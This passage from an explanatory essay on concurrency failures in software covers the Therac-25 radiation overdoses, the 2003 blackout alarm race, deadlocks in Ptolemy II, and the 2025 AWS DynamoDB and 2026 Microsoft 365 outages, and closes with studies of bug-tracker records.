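On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return several times to keep the other entries, and switched on the beam. As Leveson and Turner reconstruct it, the software did the following:

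1. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a shared variable of two bytes. When the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the task also set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry routine used one byte of the variable to look up the beam settings, which at that point were those for X-rays. It then called a routine to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
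3. Within those 8 seconds the operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom line. The keyboard task updated the shared variable and the screen.
4. Another task used the other byte to move the turntable, which went to the position for electrons.
5. The magnet routine finished without detecting the edit. The data-entry routine saw that the completion flag was set and moved on to the next phase, leaving the beam settings for X-rays in place.

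The programmer had foreseen edits while the magnets were being set. The magnet routine called a delay routine once for each of the machine's several magnets. The delay routine checked for edits only while a flag showed that magnets were being set, but it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it did not check for edits during the rest of the 8 seconds.

This is an atomicity violation, as Lu and colleagues use the term. The beam settings and the turntable position should have come from the same prescription, but an edit came between the two reads. As with the shared counter, locking each access separately would not have helped.

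The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side described this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the concentrated beam had saturated the chambers that measured the dose. The software classed the event as a pause, which the operator could clear with one key. She pressed it, as she had for many harmless stoppages, and the beam came on again. She could neither see nor hear the patient, because the treatment room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken.

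Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it.) The patient died of complications five months after the overdose.

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not produce a Malfunction 54. According to Leveson and Turner, one of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and the engineers suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm checked for one and found none. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died of the overdose within three weeks.

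This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually found that the malfunction depended on the speed of the editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. The next day an AECL engineer telephoned because he couldn't reproduce it, and he succeeded only after Hager told him to type quickly. An investigator who carefully re-enacts each step is likely to work slowly, which in this case prevented the malfunction.

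The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only failure rates above about 0.6 per cent per patient, even if all the treatments had been fair tests of the later risk. They probably were not, because the operator had become faster with practice.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he said this meant 2,700 hours of use. The company seems to have done little testing of the software separately from the machine. Edward Miller, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a narrow period. The Tyler accidents are weak support for that view, because an 8-second window is long enough for a tester to reach on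 purpose, and a test plan that varied the speed and order of edits might well have found the fault. The accidents do show that thousands of hours of ordinary operation were a poor substitute for such a plan.

### A repair for the wrong cause

AECL had investigated and modified the machine once before the accidents at Tyler. In July 1985 a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped during one treatment and displayed "no dose" each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. They changed the design so that a single failed switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position.

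AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident. Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries resembled those in a later accident that AECL traced to software. They guess that AECL got the figure by combining the probability of a switch failure with the probabilities of other interlocks failing. Such a calculation leaves out the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left it out too, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup> without justifying the number.

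AECL's repair left the fault in place, and its claim of a large gain in safety gave the people best placed to notice the next accident a reason to rule out the machine. AECL finished modifying the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, in early September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's staff considered the trays that shaped the beam, a reaction to chemotherapy and the wires in her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed in an overdose because AECL had reported such a large gain in safety. When they wrote to AECL, a supervisor replied that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

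By January 1986 an independent consultant, the Canadian regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer had each asked AECL for a separate device to check the turntable's position. This proposal did not depend on finding the cause. AECL did not fit the device at the time, and both accidents at Tyler happened later.

### A second fault at Yakima

On 17 January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed another patient because of a different error. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. During set-up, one routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other parts of the machine, adding 1 to a shared counter each time. A concurrent task checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check.

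The operator pressed the "set" button at just such a moment. The full beam came on with the mirror in place and no target, and the patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. He died in April of complications related to the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer. The programmers corrected the error with a simple change that made the routine store a fixed non-zero value instead of counting.

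Miller's doubts about testing are more convincing here. A person cannot deliberately press a button during one particular pass out of 256. AECL's investigators failed to reproduce the overdose by operating the machine, and found the error by checking the software. A programmer who keeps the limits of a byte in mind can see the problem just by reading those lines.

The Yakima accident also gave some evidence about alternatives to correcting errors one by one. After the Tyler accidents, AECL had proposed hardware and software changes to the FDA that went beyond fixing the editing fault. One was a circuit, independent of the software, to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL had not yet installed the changes at Yakima, but its quality assurance manager said they would have prevented the accident there, even though nobody had known about the counter fault when the engineers planned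 them.

The FDA now insisted on hardware interlocks for the turntable. The director of its radiological products division wrote in an internal memo that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced it was free of other software faults that could cause serious injury. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included the pulse circuit, an independent sensor on the turntable and more than twenty software changes. A consultant who later inspected the code could not be highly confident in the parts that controlled scanning and beam energy, because they were complex and he had limited time. AECL added interlocks for those functions too.

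Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting particular errors is not enough to make a system safe, because "there is always another software bug." They advise treating software as a component that will sometimes fail, and building the machine so that no single failure can kill. In their view, this does not mean that software must be perfect or that dangerous machines must do without it. They still call for extensive testing of each module, along with simple designs and records that help to diagnose errors.

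### The same fault behind an interlock

The most useful evidence in the Therac story comes from the Therac-20, an earlier machine that hurt nobody. AECL had built it with a French company, CGR, and reused some of its routines in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, tried to find the editing fault in his centre's Therac-20. He failed at first, but Leveson and Turner describe how he then connected the fault with a nuisance the centre had noticed ever since it acquired the machine. Whenever a new class of students began to use it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would stop for months.

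The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses, and concluded that the Therac-20's software had the same bug as the Therac-25's. The bug killed people on the Therac-25 but only blew fuses on the Therac-20, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam off when something was wrong.

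This is probably as close to a controlled comparison as accident reports will come. The machines differed in other ways, and nobody recorded how often the fault occurred in each. But both had the software error, so the protective circuits explain the difference in outcome without assuming that one machine had better programmers or better tests.

Because the same circuits kept the fault harmless, nobody had much reason to look for its cause, and a record without injuries was weak evidence of the code's quality. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until the Tyler investigation. Engineers who reuse software because of its good record need to know which protections produced that record. Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software still often replaced standard hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear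 power plants and weapons.

### The alarm failure in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread to eight US states and parts of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity. FirstEnergy, the utility where it began, monitored its grid with GE Energy's XA/21 system, which should have sounded an alarm whenever a line went out of service. The system's last valid alarm that day came at 2:14 p.m.

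Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained the fault to The Register. Two processes used the same data structure, and a coding error in one of them let both write to it at the same time, though only within a window of milliseconds. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

The alarm program stalled without crashing, and the XA/21 had no way to warn operators that alarms had stopped, so they assumed all was well. Unprocessed events piled up until the main server failed at 2:41. FirstEnergy's backup server took over automatically, but it inherited the stalled alarm program along with everything else, rather than starting from a clean state as Gray had wanted backups to do. It failed 13 minutes later.

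The utility's computer staff learned from automatic messages that the servers were down. They restarted the main one by 3:08 and confirmed that its programs were running, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through. No alarms were, and the staff learned of the problem only at 3:42. They discussed a complete restart of the system, but the operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information. A complete restart early the next morning fixed the fault.

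The alarm software alone had roughly a million lines of code, and finding the cause took about eight weeks. The engineers reproduced the failure in a laboratory by inserting delays into the program while they fed it alarms. The probe effect helped them here, because a delay in the middle of one process's write gives the other process more time to interfere. This made it much easier to trigger a failure that otherwise depended on a window of milliseconds.

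Unum doubted that more testing would have found the bug. He said GE had tested the software exhaustively and also used outside testers, and that the fault had never appeared in customers' three million hours of operation. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International who moderated a long-running forum on computer risks, disagreed about the remedy. He told The Register that makers of critical systems ignored extensive research on building robust software, and expected robustness "without really thinking through the design and implementation".

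Both men could be right, because they were answering different questions. More hours of the same testing would probably have found nothing, as Unum said. But GE's own engineers reproduced the failure once they controlled the timing. By then they knew that the alarm program had hung and had some idea of the conditions, unlike a tester before the blackout. Routine testing with inserted delays might still have exposed the race, and Unum's remark does not address that possibility.

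Neumann criticized the industry as a whole, citing earlier network failures, and doesn't appear to have examined the XA/21's code. According to Unum, the immediate cause was a coding error in one process, which suggests that the designers had meant to prevent the two processes from writing to the same data at once. Better design would most clearly have removed two other weaknesses, an alarm system that could stop without notice and a backup that copied the fault. A simple independent timer that raised a warning if the alarm program failed to send a signal every few seconds could have alerted the operators at about 2:15 that their alarms had stopped.

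The north-east blackout had several causes besides the race condition. Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed between 3:05 and 3:41 because they touched trees that the company had let grow too tall, and all three were carrying less than their rated load. FirstEnergy had not studied how close its system was to voltage collapse, and its operators had no training for such an emergency. The rest of the XA/21 went on collecting correct data after the alarms stopped, and neighbouring organisations telephoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own screens showed no trouble. The regional coordinator, which should also have been monitoring the system, had trouble with its own analysis software and could not see the problem in time.

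Investigators calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider collapse. Working alarms might have shown the operators the need for this, but nobody can say whether they would have acted. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, NERC, attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, and gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of an inanimate event that was not a cause. That view goes too far as a guide to what to change in software, since the silent failure did keep the operators from learning what was happening, but it fairly reflects how many other defences had failed.

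### Four years without a deadlock

The third case matters because the developers took unusual care, whereas AECL's testing was poor and outsiders cannot check GE's. Edward Lee's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Ptolemy II, a program for modelling concurrent systems. It was meant to let users change a model on screen while the model was running, so the core of the program had to ensure that no thread read a half-changed model. The group used ordinary Java threads and locks for this.

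Lee (2006) recounts in *The Problem with Threads* that the project was also an experiment in good engineering practice. The team wrote this part of the core in early 2000, and concurrency experts took part in its design and code reviews. Automatic tests ran every night on a two-processor machine and covered 100 per cent of the code. Ptolemy II became widely used, and every use exercised this code. Nobody observed a problem until the code deadlocked on 26 April 2004.

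Full coverage means the tests executed all of the code at least once. It doesn't measure how many of the possible interleavings they tried. The two threads that add to a shared counter reach full coverage in a single run, and that run may well print the right total.

Lee's conference slides, *The Problem With Threads* (2007), show part of the code, which manages links between objects. Each link has two halves, and a routine in one half holds a lock while it calls a routine in the other to find out which object that other half belongs to. According to a comment in the code, the called routine must not take a lock as well, because two threads that started from opposite halves could then deadlock. The file is dated three days after the deadlock, so the comment probably records the repair.

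The comment adds that the answering routine needs no lock because it performs a single indivisible action. This reasoning holds only if no other thread can change the value in the meantime. Without synchronisation, even an indivisible read may return an old value, and it would be part of a data race by the usual definition.

### How a thread-safety correction creates a deadlock

Lee uses a smaller example to explain why careful people make such mistakes. In the observer pattern, a common arrangement in programs, one object holds a value and a list of listeners, and it notifies every listener when the value changes. A spreadsheet cell with two charts that depend on it would be a typical use. In outline the code is:

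```
setValue(v):
    value = v
    for each x in listeners:
        x.valueChanged(v)

addListener(x):
    put x on the list of listeners
```

This works with one thread, but with two, one may add a listener while the other is going through the list. Java then raises an error that will probably end the program.

The obvious fix is to make setValue and addListener both lock the object, which stops the list from changing during a notification but can cause a deadlock. In Java this takes one extra word in front of each routine. setValue then holds the lock while it calls valueChanged, which belongs to another part of the program and may do anything, including wait for a second lock, for instance on a chart. If another thread holds the chart's lock and calls addListener, it waits for the object's lock while the first thread waits for the chart's, and neither can continue. As with Java's AddAll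 routine, nothing in the calling code shows that a second lock is involved.

A better version holds the lock only long enough to store the value and copy the list, and notifies the listeners afterwards. That removes the deadlock and lets in a different error:

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Value in the object | Last value the listeners received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | stores 5, copies the list, releases the lock | | 5 | |
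| 2 | | stores 7, copies the list, releases the lock | 7 | |
| 3 | | notifies the listeners of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | notifies the listeners of 5 | | 7 | 5 |

The object holds 7, but the last value each listener received was 5. Holding the lock throughout had kept the notifications in order, but it also made the deadlock possible. Each version of the code passes a test for the fault it was written to fix.

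The slides include a real case of a repair that caused a deadlock. Ptolemy had been in use for years without problems when a code review found code that was not thread-safe, and the team corrected it. Three days later a user in Germany reported a deadlock that the test suite had not shown. This seems to be separate from the deadlock of April 2004. According to the paper and one of the slides, the 2004 deadlock occurred in code that had been in use for four years, whereas the German report concerned a correction only days old. The slide adds that the 2004 deadlock happened during a demonstration. Some doubt remains because Lee gives no date for the German report. If the two are separate, the 2004 deadlock came from a fault that reviews and tests had missed, and only the German one was caused by a repair.

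Ptolemy's history shows that expert review and complete code coverage can both miss a deadlock in code that runs every day. It does not prove Lee's broader conclusion that programmers should stop programming directly with threads and build on deterministic components instead. Lee acknowledges that the reviews and tests removed many concurrency bugs, and many users of a modelling program would be satisfied with one observed deadlock in four years of wide use. Lee also conjectured that most multithreaded applications had so many concurrency bugs that multicore processors would expose them, and that computers could become "nearly unusable" if programmers used threads more heavily. Multicore processors are now in almost every computer and telephone, and computers have not become nearly unusable.

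### From mechanisms to frequencies

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a general claim, such as that reviewed code fully covered by tests cannot deadlock. It can also show step by step how a failure happened, or how an interlock on the Therac-20 stopped a fault that killed patients on the Therac-25. But some cases are documented in less detail than others. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about the software's development is incomplete. Even the number of accidents caused by a race is uncertain. The editing fault explains the two at Tyler and the counter explains the second at Yakima, but nobody knows what software errors, if any, caused the other three.

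We can't tell from these three cases how common timing faults are. People investigated them because patients died, because 50 million people lost power, or because the program's author was studying concurrency. Lesser failures tend to leave no such record. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that their alarms had failed before, though not in the same way, and the Chicago centre had been replacing fuses for as long as it had owned its Therac-20. Even serious events often went unreported. A US government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

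Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to specify how to handle a situation, and that few came from errors in the code. An engineer who treated these three cases as typical would therefore overestimate the share of failures caused by races and deadlocks.

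## Two cloud outages: Amazon in October 2025 and Microsoft in November 2026

FirstEnergy had a single backup for its alarm server. Large cloud services run on thousands of servers in many buildings, and software moves work away from any that fail, usually before customers notice. This did not prevent two long outages. In October 2025, a race condition at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made DynamoDB, a widely used database, unreachable in northern Virginia. In November 2026, lock contention disabled the servers that connect Microsoft's customers to their email. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe counts more than 7.7 million complaints about Microsoft's services in 60 hours on Downdetector, a site where the public reports outages. By that count, Microsoft's outage was the largest on the site since Amazon's.

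### How DynamoDB keeps its addresses current

Before a program can use DynamoDB, it has to look up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. AWS has to update the DNS records whenever it adds capacity or steers traffic away from a fault.

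AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software that makes these changes. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Another program, the Enactor, carries out the plan by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres. All three do the same work, so updates continue if one fails.

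The Enactors coordinate with locks. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the method in a conference talk (machine-made transcript by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own team needed one that would work while DynamoDB was down, so they used a DNS text record that names the Enactor holding the lock. Every batch of changes starts by deleting this record and writing it again. Route 53 makes either all the changes in a batch or none, so if another Enactor has taken the lock, the deletion fails and nothing changes. The Enactor whose batch failed then waits and tries again.

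Customers can reach DynamoDB through several endpoints, which are separate names for different kinds of connection. Each endpoint has its own lock. Howard's team could have used one lock for all of them, but decided the system was already complex enough.

Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and a record at the top of each endpoint points to the set in use. This lets an Enactor prepare a new set without affecting customers, then switch to it by changing one pointer. Because old sets accumulate, an Enactor that has finished applying a plan deletes any plans much older than the one it just applied.

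### The race on 19 October

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. With invented plan numbers, like those in Howard's talk, the sequence was:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110. It checks once that this plan is newer than the last one applied, and begins to update the endpoints one by one.
2. A fails several times in a row to get a lock it needs, and waits after each failure. Meanwhile the Planner produces many newer plans.
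3. Enactor B picks up plan 145 and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. B starts its clean-up, which looks for plans many generations older than 145.
5. A gets the lock for the main regional endpoint. Its check from step 1 is now out of date, but A does not repeat it, and replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age, although it is now the active plan.

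This left the endpoint's DNS record empty. A program that asked for DynamoDB's address received a valid reply with no address in it.

In its written account, AWS attributed step 2 to "unusually high delays", a phrase Howard later called too ambiguous. The team expected the three Enactors to fail to get locks about equally often, and it was very unusual for the same one to fail repeatedly.

The race is an atomicity violation, like the one at Tyler. Enactor A held the right lock when it wrote, but it relied on a check it had made before other Enactors changed the records. Howard's team had considered that an older plan might replace a newer one, but thought this was harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not considered that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete it immediately.

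### Why the automation could not repair the record

The next plan should have restored the addresses, but a safety feature prevented it. Whenever an Enactor changes the pointer to the active plan, it also updates a rollback record, which lets an operator return quickly to the previous plan. Both changes are in the same batch, so they succeed or fail together. With the active plan deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The code could not handle that case, so every new plan failed. Howard said that without this flaw, the outage would still have been very large but would have ended quickly.

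Having several Enactors did not help, because all three ran the same code on the same damaged records. Gray's remedy, a backup that starts from a clean state, would probably have failed too, because it repairs damage in a program's own memory and this damage was in Route 53. Engineers had to intervene manually, and many of their emergency tools did not work because those tools relied on the Enactor. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. Some customers had to wait up to 15 minutes longer for their systems to discard stored copies of the empty reply.

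### A second failure during the recovery

DynamoDB's return set off another failure in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers that host these machines. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it maintains by checking the server's state every few minutes. EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage, although virtual machines already running kept working.

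Once DynamoDB was back, the manager tried to re-establish leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, in which a system is fully occupied but makes no progress. As an invented example, suppose the manager can process 100 attempts a second and each attempt expires after a minute. It can then finish at most 6,000 waiting attempts in time. If 60,000 are waiting, the queue takes ten minutes to clear, so after the first minute every attempt the manager reaches has already expired. Each one is replaced by a new attempt at the back of the queue, which will also expire before the manager reaches it.

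AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers restricted incoming requests and began restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied their queues. Restarting worked in this case because the problem was the programs' own backlog. The manager had leases on all the servers by 5:28 a.m.

The delay had created a backlog in the program that sends network settings to new virtual machines, so some machines started without working connections. AWS's load-balancing service started using these machines too early, and its health checks then reported working equipment as failed. The service repeatedly removed this equipment and put it back, which overloaded the health checks. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover that was taking working capacity out of service.

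### Design decisions and a coding slip

Two design decisions made the race possible. The Enactor checked a plan's age in one step and relied on the result in another, with no limit on the time between them. The clean-up selected plans for deletion by age alone, so it could delete one that customers were using. Correcting either would have prevented the empty record. Howard's team already had a suitable technique for correcting the first. The batch that changes the records also checks that the Enactor still holds the lock, and a similar entry could probably have checked that the active plan was still older than the new one.

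The code that failed when the rollback record had nothing to point to contained a more ordinary mistake. That mistake extended what would have been a brief failure to more than two and a half hours, though it did not cause the race.

The line between design and coding is not clear here. After the outage the team built a formal model of the system and found that the original design was correct but the running code had diverged from it in small details. At least one of the weaknesses therefore probably entered the code later. Even a sound design will not protect a system for long unless someone checks that later changes still follow it.

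AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a validated fix by 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October. AWS also promised further protection against incorrect plans, a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can lose through failed health checks, and a test of lease recovery. It said EC2's network software would restrict new work according to the length of its queue.

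The talk also covered larger changes, including DynamoDB's move towards cells. These are separate copies of the service with separate DNS management, so that one bad update cannot affect a whole region. Howard considered putting routine changes through a slower path than emergency ones. Most new plans came from routine changes, and with fewer plans the race would never have appeared. But an emergency path that engineers rarely used might not work when they needed it.

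### Microsoft's July repair

Microsoft's outage began with a fix to the gateway servers that pass customers' requests to Microsoft 365, its email and office services. Microsoft has two separate gateway systems, and many services can switch from one to the other if something goes wrong. In July 2026 it began installing the fix on the servers of the gateway that handles Exchange Online, its email service. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) that Microsoft rolled out the change in stages over several weeks and saw no problems. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

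A defect in the change caused lock contention in a Windows process that handles incoming connections. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which summarises Microsoft's final findings, reports that the contention used up the servers' processing capacity and memory.

This failure came from contention, not a race condition. The servers stopped responding because too much work was waiting, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that threads acted in the wrong order or corrupted data. A data race detector would therefore not have flagged it.

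Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because the laboratory used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines. Lamanna wrote that the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, which let more threads run at the same time.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of cores matters. Suppose each request takes 1 millisecond of processing and needs a shared lock for 0.02 milliseconds of that time. The lock then limits the server to 50,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. A server with 16 cores can process only 16,000 requests a second, so the lock is free about two-thirds of the time even at full load. A server with 64 cores has enough processing power for 64,000, but if requests arrive faster than 50,000 a second, the queue for the lock keeps growing. A tester could fully load the 16-core server and see no sign of this problem.

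### Three conditions on 12 November

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the Exchange Online gateway, Teams traffic had moved to that gateway, and North American traffic was at its peak. IBTimes UK adds that nearly 14 per cent of capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new software version. Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had switched gateways automatically at 01:07 UTC because of a routing problem in the eastern United States. The outage began about 15 hours later, at 16:20 UTC.

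The three conditions were likely to coincide sooner or later while the defect was in place. North American traffic peaks daily, maintenance is routine, and Lamanna described the Teams switch as part of normal operations. According to Microsoft's report, the combination was within normal operating limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) calls it essentially a perfect storm, which makes it sound unluckier than it was.

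When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to working servers. The extra load made the same failure more likely on those servers, although rerouting is normally the right response. Suppose 100 equal servers share the traffic. If 14 go out of service, each of the other 86 carries 16 per cent more than usual. If half of those 86 then fail, each remaining server has to carry 2.3 times its usual load, without counting the traffic from Teams. Engineers call this a cascading failure, and according to Lamanna it spread across the fleet in less than two hours.

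Press accounts differ on how far the outage spread. Lamanna wrote that more than 80 per cent of servers were unresponsive at the lowest point, without saying where. iTnews and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* took this to mean the gateway's servers in general. Later accounts of the final report, by IBTimes UK and El Cronista (2026), specify servers in North America. The narrower reading is better because the final report replaced the preliminary version that the early articles relied on. The final report also settles the reason for the missing 14 per cent, which Lamanna had attributed to an unrelated issue the day before. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) says Microsoft observed the bug in July, but July is when the change went in.

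Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, grouped into regions, with barriers between them that should have confined the failure to one part. Lamanna wrote that "a separate issue", which he did not explain, kept the barriers from stopping the cascade. According to IBTimes UK's account of the final report, traffic moved to other regions once North American capacity was exhausted, spreading the overload.

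Microsoft could not quickly undo the change either. Its usual tools for reversing an update or turning off a new feature did not help because the defect had been in place for months. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Servers that came back early failed again under the waiting traffic, so the engineers worked on large groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time.

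### Diagnosis, containment and recovery

The times below show how each outage developed, counting from its first failures. Amazon's times come from AWS, and Microsoft's come from El Cronista and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

| | Amazon, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers identify what has failed | 50 minutes | 3 hours |
| Engineers correct the original fault | 2 hours 37 minutes | 15 hours, on part of the capacity |
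| Main effects on customers end | 14 hours 32 minutes | 23 hours 50 minutes |

After three hours, Microsoft's engineers knew that the problem was a shortage of working servers and not a surge in traffic, but they didn't know why the servers were failing. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an early public statement that attributed the outage to a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change. A change that had caused no trouble for three months was not an obvious cause.

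Both companies had plenty of information. Howard's team received hundreds of alarms, one of which pointed directly to the cause but got lost among the rest. The DNS records also had long machine-generated names, which were hard for tired people to compare at night. Microsoft engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats. In an internal memo that Reuters reviewed, vice-president Amanda Silver called the response a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several systems.

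Amazon contained its outage better. The database failure affected one region, and customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some effects spread beyond that region. Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, depended on Virginia to check certain users' credentials, so those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers. A connected system had returned wrong data, and the designers had planned only for it not responding at all.

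During both recoveries, the backlog from the outage overwhelmed systems that were otherwise ready to run. Engineers at both companies had to limit demand before service could return, because neither company's automatic recovery could handle a failure this large.

### Better tests, better design or both

Microsoft's defect is a stronger argument for testing than the Therac-25's counter fault or the XA/21 race, because it did not depend on two events falling within a few milliseconds of each other. A tester could have run a copy of the production mix of traffic on a machine with many cores and raised the load until something failed. Matching everyday conditions might not have been enough, since Microsoft's production servers had handled real traffic for three months without any visible problem. The load had to exceed normal levels, as it did in production on 12 November.

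Those three months were also weaker evidence than the number of servers would suggest, because peak traffic reaches all of them at once. The strength of the evidence depended on how often the gateway had run under the dangerous combination of load and reduced capacity, and it may never have done so. Silver's memo quoted Lamanna as saying that the component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Engineers could easily have taken that history as evidence that the next failure would be acceptable too.

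A better load test would have caught this defect but left the cascade possible. Any fault that makes servers fail under load can spread if the remaining servers have to accept all the traffic. Most of Microsoft's planned remedies therefore concern design. Windows Central lists smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity, a change in how Teams responds to failures, and traffic distribution that does not produce cascades. IBTimes UK adds load shedding, in which a server refuses some requests so that it can keep answering the rest. These measures have a drawback. A partition that refuses its neighbour's traffic protects its own customers, but the neighbour's customers lose service in cases where sharing capacity would have kept it running.

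Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch Amazon's race. Howard said that a unit test, which checks a small part of a program, might run a million times without producing the sequence. If it did fail once, a programmer might take the failure for a glitch and run the test again, a natural mistake given Gray's observation about faults that vanish on a second try. A test that controlled the order of events would be much more likely to catch the race. The failure requires about three ordering constraints: A checks before B applies its plan, B applies its plan before A overwrites it, and A overwrites it before the clean-up deletes the old one. A tester could also make the clean-up delete plans once they were two generations old, so that a short delay would be enough to cause the failure. Such a test is easier to think of after the outage, and repeating the freshness check at the moment of writing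 would have been simpler than testing for the race.

The collapse of EC2's lease manager was different because a tester working at sufficient scale can deliberately reproduce its trigger, the return of a service after a long absence. AWS already ran large-scale tests but decided to add one for this recovery. Its engineers also plan to limit incoming work in the network software that later fell behind, which would help against backlogs that no test had anticipated.

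Both outages arose from mechanisms that engineers had added to make services more reliable. Amazon ran more than one Enactor so that DNS updates would continue if a data centre failed, but this allowed two Enactors to race. Microsoft's automatic rerouting keeps users connected when a gateway server fails, but it also allowed one failed server to overload the next. Lamanna wrote that rerouting happens often and normally keeps the service running. The investigators counted the hours lost in the two outages, but nobody has published a count of the outages these mechanisms prevented.

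## What studies of bug records show about how failures are triggered

Millions of people noticed the Amazon and Microsoft outages, and both companies published explanations, but most failures leave only an entry in a bug tracker, a database where users and programmers report faults, discuss their causes and attach fixes. Researchers can sample these entries to count how many failures depend on timing, which they could not learn from a few famous cases.

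### Two threads and four steps

Lu and colleagues took their 105 concurrency bugs from the trackers of four large open-source programs: MySQL, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and OpenOffice. Together the trackers held more than half a million reports. They searched these for words such as "race", "deadlock" and "atomic", then randomly picked about 500 matching reports that clearly explained the cause and included the repair. They checked these by hand and kept 31 deadlocks and 74 other concurrency bugs.

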